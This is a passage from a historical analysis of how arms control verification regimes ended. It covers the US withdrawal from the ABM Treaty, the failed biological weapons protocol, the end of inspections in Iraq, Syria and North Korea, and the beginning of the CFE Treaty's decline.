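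Some of the treaty's technical terms were also outdated. It allowed defences against shorter-range missiles but forbade making them capable of stopping strategic ones, and it did not define the boundary between the two types of missile. In 1972 the parties had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres as strategic. By that standard, the Congressional Research Service explained, the treaty would cover defences against many modern regional missiles. China, for example, had one with a range of 3,500 kilometres. The United States had become keen on such defences after Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991.

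The two countries negotiated a solution to this problem in agreements of September 1997. A defensive system whose interceptors flew slower than 3 kilometres per second would be exempt from the treaty's limits, provided nobody tested it against targets faster than 5 kilometres per second or with a range above 3,500 kilometres. Faster interceptors were subject to the same testing rule and could not be based in space. Each government would decide for itself whether its faster systems complied. Russia wanted tighter limits because it feared that the United States might use these systems against Russian missiles.

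Other opponents claimed that the treaty had already lapsed. Douglas Feith and George Miron, two Washington lawyers, argued in the 1990s that a political treaty between two states lapses automatically when one of them ceases to exist. On their theory, a state survives a revolution, so Russia after 1917 was the same state under a new government. But in December 1991 the republics dissolved the Soviet Union and, in Feith's account, agreed that none of them would be its successor. Rivkin and Casey (2000), in *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong*, cited a 1998 letter in which prominent senators told President Clinton that the treaty no longer bound the United States. The Heritage Foundation's *Recognizing the Obvious, Bush Should Declare The ABM Treaty Dead* concluded that even the six months' notice was not technically necessary.

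Feith and Miron also went to court on behalf of about forty members of Congress. The judges refused to rule until the politicians had tried harder to settle the matter among themselves.

The best reply is how the governments acted. The George H. W. Bush and Clinton administrations treated the treaty as in force, and so did Russia. They completed another five-yearly review in October 1993, almost two years after the Soviet Union had dissolved. At a 1992 conference in Bishkek, all the former republics except the Baltic states agreed to take on Soviet treaty obligations jointly, which is difficult to reconcile with Feith's account. The United States had also worked out which states would succeed the Soviet Union in its other arms treaties with Washington, and it wanted to keep those treaties. Both remaining partners kept reviewing the ABM Treaty and arguing about it, so they had not abandoned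 it by consent.

After the Soviet Union broke up, it was unclear which states had taken its place in the treaty. The Soviet Union had left early-warning radars in Ukraine, Latvia, Kazakhstan and Azerbaijan, and its test range for interceptors was in Kazakhstan. If Russia alone inherited the treaty, these would all be on foreign soil, where the treaty did not allow them. In September 1997 the United States, Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine therefore signed a memorandum on succession. It named the four former Soviet states as parties, treated their combined territory as one country's and allowed them a single defended site in total. The radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan could keep running if their hosts agreed.

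The memorandum never took effect. The Clinton administration at first denied that it needed the Senate's approval, then promised to submit the memorandum after senators attached a condition to an unrelated treaty. Some of those senators wanted to use the vote to debate the whole ABM Treaty. Clinton left office without submitting the memorandum, and Russia had made its own ratification depend on steps the United States never took. *Authority of the President to Suspend Certain Provisions of the ABM Treaty* (2001), a November opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, states that one could argue "with considerable force" that the treaty had not survived the end of the Soviet Union. If it had, the opinion adds, it now seemed to bind only the United States and Russia.

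The failed memorandum seems to have left the status of three smaller states unclear, but not Russia's, since both Moscow and Washington accepted that Russia was bound. Miron (2002) disagreed, devoting some 150 pages to the question in *Did the ABM Treaty of 1972 Remain in Force*, published the year US withdrawal ended the treaty.

Many of the officials who ended the treaty had disliked it long before it could have become obsolete. Feith, the Pentagon's policy chief in 2001, told the anniversary audience that its rationale had been dubious or "flatly wrong, even during the Cold War", and that he could see the "political utility" of Bush's argument that the end of the Cold War had made it obsolete. Ronald Reagan had attacked its premise in 1983. People who already thought the treaty a mistake then were unlikely to want to update it in 2001, though their opposition doesn't make the claim about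 changed times false.

### From the speech of 1 May to the notice of 13 December

As a candidate in September 2000, Bush had promised to offer Russia amendments that would make missile defences consistent with the treaty. Within days of his inauguration, the White House sent new talking points to every department and embassy. Officials were now to call the treaty a relic of the Cold War instead of the cornerstone of strategic stability. Joseph recalled that writing this "felt rather good".

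In the May speech Bush said that the country must "move beyond the constraints" of the treaty, without saying how. John Rood, who had just joined Joseph's staff, asked Joseph what the phrase meant and learned that they still had to define it. It could mean modification, phased withdrawal or complete withdrawal. Outside the administration, Daalder and Lindsay (2001), in *Missile Defense Plan Short on Substance*, concluded the day after the speech that Bush had pronounced the treaty dead, and Kirgis thought he was preparing to plead a fundamental change of circumstances under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention.

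That plea would have been hard to win. Russia could have cited the commission's duty to consider strategic changes, and the regular reviews, as proof that the parties had foreseen change. The United States could have answered that they had foreseen new weapons and new rivals, but hardly the disappearance of one of the two signatories. The United States never had to make that case. By August John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, was saying that it might use the treaty's withdrawal clause if Russia did not agree to modifications within months.

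The administration had not settled the matter internally. Secretary of State Colin Powell wanted only the changes that planned tests made necessary. Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, asked for a paper on possible amendments, and Rood went through the treaty article by article looking for the fewest words he could change. He ended up replacing "prohibited" with "permitted" throughout, which reversed the meaning of each provision. Rood said that Rice did not bring up amending the treaty again.

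Rood had a point that a ban on territorial defence cannot be amended to allow territorial defence and remain the same ban. But his argument assumed amendments broad enough to permit the administration's whole programme. Clinton had proposed a smaller first step, which would have allowed only the limited defence then in development, with further rounds of amendments to follow. Rood thought the Russians had seen little reason to agree to one round when they would then be asked for another. He also thought they had correctly guessed that Clinton would never withdraw from the treaty.

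Bush and President Vladimir Putin discussed the treaty at Ljubljana, Genoa, Shanghai, Washington and finally Crawford, Texas. At Powell's urging, American officials also briefed General Yuri Baluyevsky, deputy chief of the Russian general staff, to find out whether Russia could accept that the planned activities complied with the treaty. He answered that Russia expected the United States to comply for as long as it was a party, and that the activities would clearly violate the treaty. Rood agreed and added that this was "the very point of the activity".

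Russia refused to reinterpret the treaty, but it is harder to know whether it would have accepted an amendment. Daryl Kimball, who directed a Washington group that supported the treaty, complained in the Arms Control Association's *ABM Treaty Withdrawal* that Bush's officials had refused to offer or even consider one. Rood's account largely supports his claim. As late as November, Powell was publicly arguing that the United States should stay in the treaty and tell Moscow which tests it planned.

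The White House had other legal options. In the November memorandum, the Office of Legal Counsel advised that the president could suspend parts of the treaty on his own authority and without Russia's consent. It said American constitutional law allowed this even if it broke international law. Bush did not use that power or rely on the theory that the treaty had lapsed. Feith remembered Donald Rumsfeld, the defense secretary, telling him early on that the president would act as if the treaty were in force and withdraw under its terms.

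### A relic and a threat

On 13 December, in *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001), Bush called the treaty one of the "last vestiges" of the Cold War. The same day the State Department sent identical notes to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*. The department said the United States was withdrawing because several states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, some were prepared to use them against the United States, and a number of states were developing long-range missiles to deliver them. It also acknowledged that the Soviet Union had ceased to exist and that relations with Russia had become cooperative, but it didn't give either fact as the reason for leaving.

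Washington had to take this line in its notes because Article XV, the withdrawal clause, let a party leave only if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. The end of the Cold War was extraordinary, but it had made the United States safer. Washington therefore had to name a danger and could not rely on the treaty being out of date.

Withdrawing under Article XV required the United States to decide that its interests were in jeopardy, say why and wait six months. To plead changed circumstances instead, it would have had to meet all five conditions of Article 62 while Russia disputed them. Using Article XV also protected other agreements. If the fall of the Soviet Union had been enough to end the ABM Treaty, Russia could have tried the same argument on START I, the 1991 treaty that was reducing its long-range missiles. The six-month wait kept the United States bound by the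 ABM Treaty until 13 June 2002. Two days later the head of the Pentagon's Missile Defense Agency attended a groundbreaking ceremony for interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska.

Kirgis saw a drawback to this route as well. If Russia acquiesced, the American grounds might become a precedent for leaving other arms-control treaties with similar clauses.

Missiles were spreading, but the danger to American territory was mostly still to come. The attackers of 11 September had used airliners. By 2003 North Korea had not flight-tested any missile in a form that could reach the United States, and it first successfully tested intercontinental missiles in 2017. An administration can reasonably start work on a defence before the missile it fears exists, but Lisbeth Gronlund of the Union of Concerned Scientists, speaking at the Arms Control Association on the day of the announcement, argued that the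 treaty did not restrict the tests the Pentagon needed to do soon. The activities the Pentagon had cited included tracking long-range missiles with a ship's radar that its own studies had already found unsuitable, and building test silos at a site from which it could not fire test missiles for safety reasons.

No one had the power to review the decision. Thirty-one members of the House of Representatives sued Bush two days before the treaty ended, arguing that he needed the consent of Congress. A federal judge dismissed the case that December without deciding whether they were right.

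### What happened afterwards

Russia's first reaction was mild. Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said that it did not threaten Russian security. On 14 June 2002, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Moscow declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. This was almost certainly a response to the withdrawal, since Russian officials had long said that reductions in missiles depended on limits on defences. START II had never entered into force, and Boese judged the declaration largely symbolic, but it did end the prospect of a ban that American negotiators had wanted.

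By then Bush and Putin had signed the Moscow Treaty, on 24 May 2002. It limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012, a cut of about two-thirds by Rood's calculation. The treaty had no declarations or inspections of its own, and the parties relied on those in START I, which expired in December 2009, three years before the deadline for the new limits. A party could also leave on three months' notice without citing an extraordinary event.

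By comparison, ending the ABM Treaty did little to reduce monitoring. The treaty had no inspections, and START I separately banned interference with satellites. But the two governments did lose the commission, the only place where they were obliged to discuss missile defences.

Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment made one of the few numerical predictions. He expected Russia to have about 1,000 deployed strategic warheads by the end of the decade if the treaties survived. Without them, he thought it could have 2,000, or as many as 4,000 if relations turned bad. In 2010 Russia accepted the New START limit of 1,550. That is more than he forecast with the treaties in place and far below his worst case, although such totals depend on how a treaty counts bombers. He also expected China to speed up its nuclear modernisation. China's rapid expansion came only around 2020, too late to attribute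 much of it to the withdrawal.

A year after the withdrawal, Boese found almost none of the rapid progress towards an effective defence that supporters of leaving the treaty had predicted. The main interceptor system had hit its target in five of eight attempts, but these were essentially repeats of the same test, and a transponder on the target helped guide the interceptor towards it. General Ronald Kadish, who ran the programme, said that leaving the treaty had "taken our excuses away".

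The first interceptors went into service in 2004. *Did abandoning the ABM Treaty make America safer?* (Farabaugh and Holmes, 2019), an article for an arms-control advocacy group, counted successes in less than 55 per cent of the system's tests by 2019. It also cited estimates by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the Missile Defense Agency had received about $142 billion since 2002, including $67 billion for this system.

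Ten years after the withdrawal, Rood counted 30 ground-based interceptors. This was fewer than a third of the number that the treaty had allowed at a permitted site, but the treaty ruled them out because of their location and purpose. Rood saw better evidence that withdrawal had been worthwhile in the radars stationed in Japan and Turkey and the interceptors that the Obama administration planned to base in Europe. He was right that the treaty would have been an obstacle to these. It would also have banned the space-based interceptors that the Trump administration announced in 2025. The treaty therefore did constrain American defences, though engineering constrained them more in the early years.

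At the anniversary event, Rood made fun of a 2001 *New York Times* editorial that had called the withdrawal an invitation to an arms race, saying the invitation had apparently got lost in the mail. In March 2018 Putin presented several new weapons, including a manoeuvring glide vehicle, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, and described them as Russia's answer to the American withdrawal and the missile defences that followed.

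The designs partly support him, since they are expensive ways to deliver a warhead and make little sense unless one is worried about interceptors. However, Soviet engineers had worked on gliding warheads in the 1980s, while the treaty was in force, because Reagan's research programme had alarmed Moscow. After the withdrawal, Russia twice agreed to reduce its arsenal. By 2018 it had annexed Crimea, and its relations with the United States were poor for many reasons besides missile defence. A few dozen interceptors with a mediocre test record could not have stopped an attack with more than a thousand warheads, but Moscow could reasonably fear a much larger defence later, now that no agreement limited its size. The withdrawal gave Russia a motive for such weapons and a good public justification, but it is much less clear that keeping the treaty would have prevented them.

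### The biological weapons protocol

While the missile talks were under way, the United States also rejected a plan for a new verification body. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Soviet Union joined it and ran a huge secret weapons programme anyway, as President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. From 1995 member states negotiated a protocol in Geneva to add an inspection system. Under the chairman's draft of spring 2001, states would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, and a new international organisation would have visited declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

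On 25 July 2001 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He objected that verification methods which worked for other weapons did not suit biology, though he did not call the ban itself outdated. A missile silo is large, immobile and built for one purpose, whereas the equipment that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a team with a few hours' warning can sterilise it. A small frozen sample is enough to start production again. A cheating government would not declare its weapons laboratory, so inspectors would spend their time at honest sites, where they might learn trade secrets or details of defensive research. Mahley concluded that the protocol would not raise confidence in compliance and would do little to deter cheating.

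Supporters of the draft, including close American allies, mostly accepted that no inspectorate could prove the absence of biological weapons. They wanted declarations, which would give investigators a baseline, and a standing right to investigate, which would make cheating riskier. They could also point out that American negotiators had pressed for weaker visits, partly to protect industry, and so had helped produce the draft that Washington now found too weak.

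Mahley's technical point was strong, but the problem he described was not new. Biological equipment already served both peaceful and military purposes in 1972, and this was well known when the negotiations began in 1995. In November the Bush administration offered alternatives, such as national criminal laws and a UN procedure for investigating suspicious outbreaks, but none would have created a permanent inspectorate. At a conference in December, the administration tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the delegates adjourned for a year without agreement. A few days later, Cirincione said at the Arms Control Association that Washington had "torpedoed" the talks.

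Because the protocol was only a draft, the United States could reject it without giving notice or a statement of extraordinary events. A government that thinks an inspection method is unsuitable can reject it far more easily before the treaty exists than after. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no verification body. In September 2025, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI-based verification system.

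## Iraq, Syria and North Korea: ending the inspectors' mandate, 1991–2024

The biological weapons protocol failed before it had any inspectors. It is harder to remove inspectors who already have a mandate, but governments did so in Iraq, Syria and North Korea, in quite different ways. In each country, the ban remained in force after the inspectors checking compliance were gone, although North Korea denies that it is still bound.

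### Two inspectorates in Iraq

In April 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it in resolution 687 to give up its chemical and biological weapons and all missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to supervise this and gave the nuclear work to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. Because Iraq's duties came from a Council order, it had no withdrawal clause to use and could only cooperate or obstruct.

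Iraq destroyed large quantities of weapons under supervision but hid its production of biological agents until 1995. The inspectors also uncovered work on the nerve agent VX, and papers from a chicken farm showed that the concealment was deliberate. Demetrius Perricos, who later ran the inspections, recalled this history in a briefing summarised in the United Nations' *Security Council Terminates Weapons Inspectors’ Mandate in Iraq by Vote of 14-0-1* (2007).

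By 1998 Iraq was arguing that it had nothing left to declare and that further cooperation would bring no reward. The second point was reasonable, because although Resolution 687 promised to end the ban on Iraqi exports once Iraq had disarmed, Madeleine Albright, the US secretary of state, said in 1997 that Washington did not agree that disarmament would be enough to end it. Iraq also accused UNSCOM of spying for the United States. In January 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi security services.

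Iraq stopped cooperating in October 1998 and agreed to resume in November under the threat of bombing. On 15 December UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, reported that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. He withdrew his staff the next day, hours before the United States and Britain began four days of air strikes. The inspectors left because of the coming attack, although people often say that Iraq expelled them. Iraq then refused to let them return.

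In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). Its inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan from governments, as many of UNSCOM's had been, which partly answered the complaint about spying. Iraq kept the new commission out for almost three years and admitted it only when an American invasion looked likely.

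Between 27 November 2002 and 17 March 2003, UNMOVIC made 731 inspections at 411 sites, 88 of which no UN inspector had visited before. It found no evidence that Iraq had continued or restarted its weapons programmes, but it found a few undeclared chemical warheads, all empty and apparently made before 1990. It was also supervising the destruction of a type of missile that exceeded the permitted range. Its inspectors had already left when it gave the Council a list of unresolved disarmament questions on 19 March, and the invasion began within a day.

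### A purpose fulfilled, or a war

After the invasion, the United States and Britain kept UNMOVIC out of Iraq and searched the country with their own team, the Iraq Survey Group. The commission still had its full mandate, but it spent its last four years in New York without access to Iraq.

In April 2007 Iraq's foreign minister, Hoshyar Zebari, asked the Council to end the mandate, saying that no "legal or technical grounds" for it remained. The Council ended it on 29 June in resolution 1762, by fourteen votes to none, with Russia abstaining. The resolution also reaffirmed Iraq's duty to stay disarmed. Britain's ambassador said the Council was only changing its approach to Iraqi weapons, not dropping the issue.

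The claim that the inspectors' job was done was largely true. The Iraq Survey Group had found no significant stockpile, and the American ambassador told the Council that most of Iraq's chemical munitions had gone in 1991. If so, most of Iraq's weapons were already gone in 1998 and 2003, when Iraq could not persuade the Council that they were.

But the inspectors never certified this. Perricos told the Council that it would have to accept a "residue of uncertainty". UNMOVIC had lost track of more than 7,900 pieces of equipment with civilian and military uses. Intruders had broken into Muthanna, once Iraq's main chemical weapons plant, where old munitions lay in bunkers that UNSCOM had seen sealed in 1994. Insurgents were already mixing chlorine with explosives. Perricos thought that taking samples, interviewing people and reviewing the Survey Group's papers could have settled some but not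 all of the open questions.

Russia abstained because UNMOVIC had not certified that the file could be closed. South Africa voted in favour but thought the decision should have rested on a UN assessment. The objection was fair, because most of the new evidence came from the two governments that had invaded Iraq after making false claims about the same weapons. The war ended UNMOVIC's inspections in 2003. Its purpose had been mostly fulfilled by then, so the formal closure four years later was easy to defend.

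The closure also left Iraq to monitor its own chemical industry for more than a year and a half, which Perricos had warned against. Iraq did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans such weapons and has its own inspectors, until February 2009.

### Why an end date matters

The Security Council needs nine of its fifteen votes to make a substantive decision, and any of the five permanent members can veto one. UNMOVIC's mandate had no end date, so ending it required a resolution, which Russia could have vetoed. According to Heinlein's report for Voice of America, the Russian ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said Russia chose "not to block" the resolution because the Council had met some of Russia's requirements.

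If a mandate expires on a fixed date, the veto has the opposite effect. The body continues only if the Council votes to renew it, so one permanent member can end it. Lawyers sometimes call this the reverse veto. The member doesn't have to withdraw from an agreement, give notice or show the legal grounds that Articles 60 and 62 of the Vienna Convention require.

### The Russian vetoes on Syria

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, outside Damascus. The treaty's inspectorate is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). When reports of chemical attacks continued, an OPCW fact-finding mission investigated whether they had happened, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible. In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative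 Mechanism, run by the UN and the OPCW, to identify those responsible.

The Mechanism blamed Syrian government forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015 and for using sarin at Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017. It blamed the Islamic State group for two other attacks. The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) lists the findings.

The mandate was due to expire on 17 November 2017. On 24 October, two days before the Mechanism published its findings on Khan Shaykhun, the United States put a one-year renewal to the vote. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, asked the Council to wait until 7 November so that it could receive and discuss the report before extending the mandate, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The Council refused to wait, and Russia vetoed the draft. Supporters of an early vote said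 a late renewal the previous year had driven away experienced staff. Uruguay's ambassador said it had taken six months to get the Mechanism working again.

Nebenzia's request was reasonable that day because the mandate had more than three weeks left. His objections to the Mechanism's methods also had some substance. Its investigators had not visited Khan Shaykhun, and Russia complained that nobody could show an unbroken chain of custody for the evidence. Egypt and China also wanted visits to the sites. Nebenzia reminded the Council that American claims about Iraq had misled it in 2003.

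On 16 November Russia vetoed a second American draft, although the United States had added language on high methodological standards and reporting any denial of access. In its own draft, Russia asked for teams to visit Khan Shaykhun and the Shayrat airbase, and praised Syria's "full and profound cooperation". That draft won only four votes (the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate*).

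The vote on the following evening is the best evidence of what Russia wanted. Japan proposed to extend the Mechanism for just thirty days while the UN Secretary-General drew up proposals on its structure and methods. Twelve members voted in favour. Russia vetoed this too, a few hours before the mandate ran out, and Nebenzia said no extension was possible until the Council had corrected the flaws, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017). A government that wanted to repair the Mechanism would have lost very little by extending it for a month.

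Russia argued that the Mechanism worked badly, and because its mandate had an end date, Russia did not have to convince anyone. Russia never claimed that the Mechanism was obsolete, which would have been hard to argue, since Sweden's ambassador counted sixty alleged attacks still to investigate.

### A successor in The Hague

Supporters of the Mechanism moved the work to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention told the organisation's staff to identify who had used chemical weapons in Syria. The decision passed by 82 votes to 24, with 26 abstentions, well above the two-thirds of votes cast that the treaty requires.

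Russia argued that only the Security Council may take coercive measures against states and that assigning blame is part of that power. Iran said that the convention gave the OPCW's staff no such role. McLeish reports in *Chemical weapons* that other opponents thought the change needed a formal amendment. The convention does not mention a standing team to assign blame, and the majority relied on the members' general power to oversee how states carry out the convention. But Russia's claim about coercion is weak, because identifying who used a chemical weapon does not force any state to do anything.

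The opponents then opposed the budget. In October 2018 the OPCW's Executive Council voted 27 to 5 for a budget that included the new work, one vote short of the required two-thirds of its 41 members. The full conference passed the budget the next month by 99 votes to 27. McLeish also recounts a Dutch government statement that its intelligence service stopped Russian military intelligence officers in April 2018 as they prepared to hack into the OPCW's network from nearby.

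The OPCW's new group, the Investigation and Identification Team, started work in June 2019, nineteen months after the Mechanism's mandate ran out.

### North Korea's one-day notice

North Korea joined the NPT, the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, in 1985 but did not admit IAEA inspectors until 1992. They soon found that the amount of plutonium it said it had separated did not match their samples. In February 1993 the agency demanded access to two sites at Yongbyon, the main nuclear complex, because it suspected they held undeclared waste.

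On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires of a state that intends to withdraw. It cited a joint American and South Korean military exercise and accused the IAEA of partiality for relying on American intelligence. The agency had used American satellite photographs. On 11 June, with one day of the notice period left, North Korea announced after talks with the United States that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

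North Korea then claimed a special status, partly in the treaty and partly out, and restricted what inspectors could do. In 1994 it unloaded the fuel from its reactor without letting them take the measurements that would have shown how much plutonium it had made earlier. Under the Agreed Framework, a deal with the United States that October, North Korea froze its Yongbyon plants under IAEA monitoring in return for promised fuel oil and two power reactors.

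The deal collapsed in late 2002. American officials accused North Korea of a secret programme to enrich uranium, and the oil shipments stopped. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors, who left on 31 December. On 10 January 2003 the government declared that its withdrawal from the NPT was effective immediately, arguing that it had served all but one day of the notice period ten years before.

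North Korea's case for leaving the NPT is stronger than it first sounds. The treaty lets each party decide for itself whether its supreme interests are in jeopardy. President Bush had put North Korea in an "axis of evil" a year earlier, and the promised reactors were years behind schedule. The other parties had also received some warning.

But the NPT does not provide for suspending a notice of withdrawal. If a state can keep a nearly expired notice in reserve, it can leave at any time with almost no warning, and the other parties lose the three months in which they might change its mind or prepare. The events of 2002 were also new, so they required a new statement of reasons and a new three-month notice period. On that view, North Korea could not leave before 10 April 2003. Some governments went further and held that it had not met the treaty's conditions for withdrawal at all and was still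 a party.

The NPT's members never settled whether North Korea was still a party. When they met in the spring of 2003, the chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, kept North Korea's nameplate himself so that no one would have to decide whether to put it on the table. The record is less definite than Finke's claim that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded in resolution 1718 that it retract its announcement of withdrawal, and ordered it to follow the rules that apply to parties to the NPT. The order binds North Korea whether or not it is still a party, so the Council did not have to settle the legal dispute.

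The end of inspections mattered more in practice than the legal dispute. The seals had covered about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained enough plutonium for several bombs, and North Korea said in 2003 that it had reprocessed the rods. Inspectors returned to Yongbyon in 2007 to monitor a shutdown, but North Korea expelled them again in April 2009. Since then the IAEA has had to monitor the site by satellite.

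### The end of the Panel of Experts

Resolution 1718 also imposed sanctions, which the Council tightened repeatedly until December 2017, with Russia and China voting in favour. In 2009 the Council created a Panel of Experts to report on whether states were applying the sanctions. The panel had eight members in its later years, including one from Russia and one from China. Without access to North Korea, it traced ships and bank accounts, examined cargo that other governments had seized, and wrote to states and companies for explanations.

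The sanctions had no end date, but the panel's mandate lasted only about a year at a time. The Council renewed it every year until 28 March 2024, when Russia vetoed the renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. The mandate ended on 30 April.

Nebenzia told the Council that the sanctions had lost their relevance and no longer matched reality. He argued that they had not stopped North Korea from building nuclear weapons and that they burdened ordinary people. He also said the panel had come to repeat Western claims and analyse newspaper stories and poor-quality photographs. Russia had offered to keep the panel if the Council agreed to review the sanctions every year.

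The objection to sanctions with no end date has considerable merit. North Korea tested its most powerful bomb in 2017, after eleven years of sanctions. It paused its nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018, but the UN Security Council eased none of the sanctions, although it had promised to adjust them in light of North Korea's conduct. Russia and China proposed some relief in 2019, without success. A rule with no end date and no working way to revise it can outlast its usefulness, as paragraph 13(d) of the Korean armistice did.

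The United States answered that Russia was protecting its own purchases. The panel had been investigating reports that North Korea was violating the sanctions by supplying Russia with arms for the war in Ukraine. South Korea's ambassador compared the veto to smashing a security camera to avoid being caught. In April, days before the mandate ended, the panel's experts reported that missile debris in Kharkiv, Ukraine, came from a North Korean weapon.

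Russia argued against the sanctions, but its veto ended only the monitoring. Lifting the sanctions would have needed a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could have vetoed. Russia therefore remained legally bound by rules that it called out of date, while the UN's experts could no longer report whether it was obeying them. If sanctions are failing because states evade them, that is also a reason to want better reporting on which states are evading them. Russia had voted for the sanctions until 2017, and the largest change in its own situation since then was its need for ammunition.

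### What the replacements could see

In October 2024 eleven states, including the United States, South Korea and Japan, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the panel's work outside the UN. Its first report, in May 2025, covered North Korea's military trade with Russia. The team estimated that North Korea had sent Russia up to nine million artillery and rocket rounds in 2024, at least 100 ballistic missiles and more than 11,000 troops. Both countries had admitted the troop deployment a month earlier, which supports that part of the report. In its second report, in October 2025, the team estimated that North Korea had stolen about $2.8 billion in cryptocurrency since January 2024.

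The team can use its members' intelligence. Unlike the panel, which amended a report in 2018 after Russia objected, it does not have to negotiate its wording with a Russian colleague. But a government that received a letter from the panel knew that the Security Council had asked it to cooperate. The new team has no such authority and, like the panel, has no access to North Korea. Its members are the United States and its allies, so a state that does not want to believe its findings can easily dismiss them.

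The OPCW's Syrian team kept an international mandate, but for years it too worked mainly from outside, and it cannot compel anyone to hand over evidence. By January 2026 it had issued five reports identifying those responsible for seven attacks, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. The fifth concerned chlorine dropped on Kafr Zeita in October 2016. The team used witnesses, laboratory samples, satellite images and the gas cylinder itself, and found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the cylinder (OPCW, 2026).

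The team also had full access to Syria for the first time during that investigation, because President Bashar al-Assad had fled in December 2024 and the new government let it in. It still found no concrete information to support the old government's account. This finding concerns only one attack, not the one at Khan Shaykhun, but it suggests that investigators working from outside could reach sound conclusions about particular attacks.

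OPCW inspectors could not find hidden weapons in this way. In May 2026 they visited sites that Assad's government had never declared and found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets, the Associated Press (2026) reported. Some of the rockets were of the type used at Ghouta in 2013, according to a briefing to the Security Council published by the United Nations. By November the new government had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents on the old programme, its emergencies minister said in Asharq Al-Awsat's *«حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية» تشيد بدور دمشق في التخلص من إرث برنامج الأسد* (2026).

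Even with this access, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 questions about Syria's original declaration, by Defence24's count. Syria's ambassador to the organisation, Mohamad Katoub, doubts that a fully accurate declaration will ever be possible, partly because Israeli air strikes have complicated the search (Arms Control Association, *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026).

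## Conventional forces, intermediate-range missiles and Open Skies, 2007–2025

In Europe, the Cold War rivals agreed to check each other under three treaties, unlike in Iraq, Syria and North Korea, where international inspectors checked one suspect country at a time. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned a whole class of missiles. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) of 1990 limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons, and the Open Skies Treaty of 1992 let countries photograph each other's territory from the air. By the end of 2023, neither Russia nor the United States was carrying out any of the three.

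### Limits for two blocs

The negotiators of the CFE Treaty wanted to make a surprise attack by massed armour impossible. Between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could each keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters, according to a summary by the broadcaster RFE/RL. The treaty also divided this area into zones centred on Germany, as Graef explains in *The end of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*. The borderlands of the Soviet Union, Norway and Turkey formed one zone, known as the flanks, so that neither side could mass its permitted tanks there.

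Each country gave the others a detailed account of its heavy weapons every year and reported changes in between. Inspectors compared these accounts with what they found. According to the American non-profit NTI, each country had to accept a quota of inspections at its declared sites and a further quota of challenge inspections elsewhere on its territory. Simonet (2025), in *The CFE Treaty Is Dead*, counts more than 72,000 pieces of equipment eliminated and more than 5,500 inspections over twenty years.

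### Russia's case in 2007

The Warsaw Pact dissolved in 1991, before the treaty entered into force. By 2004 NATO had admitted all of Moscow's former allies in the treaty's eastern group (Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Romania and Bulgaria), but under the treaty their tanks still counted towards the eastern ceiling. NATO had also admitted Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which had never joined the treaty and so were not bound by its limits.

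In July 2007 the Russian Foreign Ministry called the treaty "hopelessly outdated" in a statement that its ambassador in Geneva passed to the United Nations (Loshchinin, 2007, *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*). The ministry argued that the enlarged alliance exceeded the limits set for the old one. It also said that the flank limits, which restricted where Russia could put weapons on its own territory, no longer made any sense and hindered the fight against terrorism. Later that month, President Vladimir Putin told military officers that the treaty "has clearly come to contradict reality" (RFE/RL, 2007).

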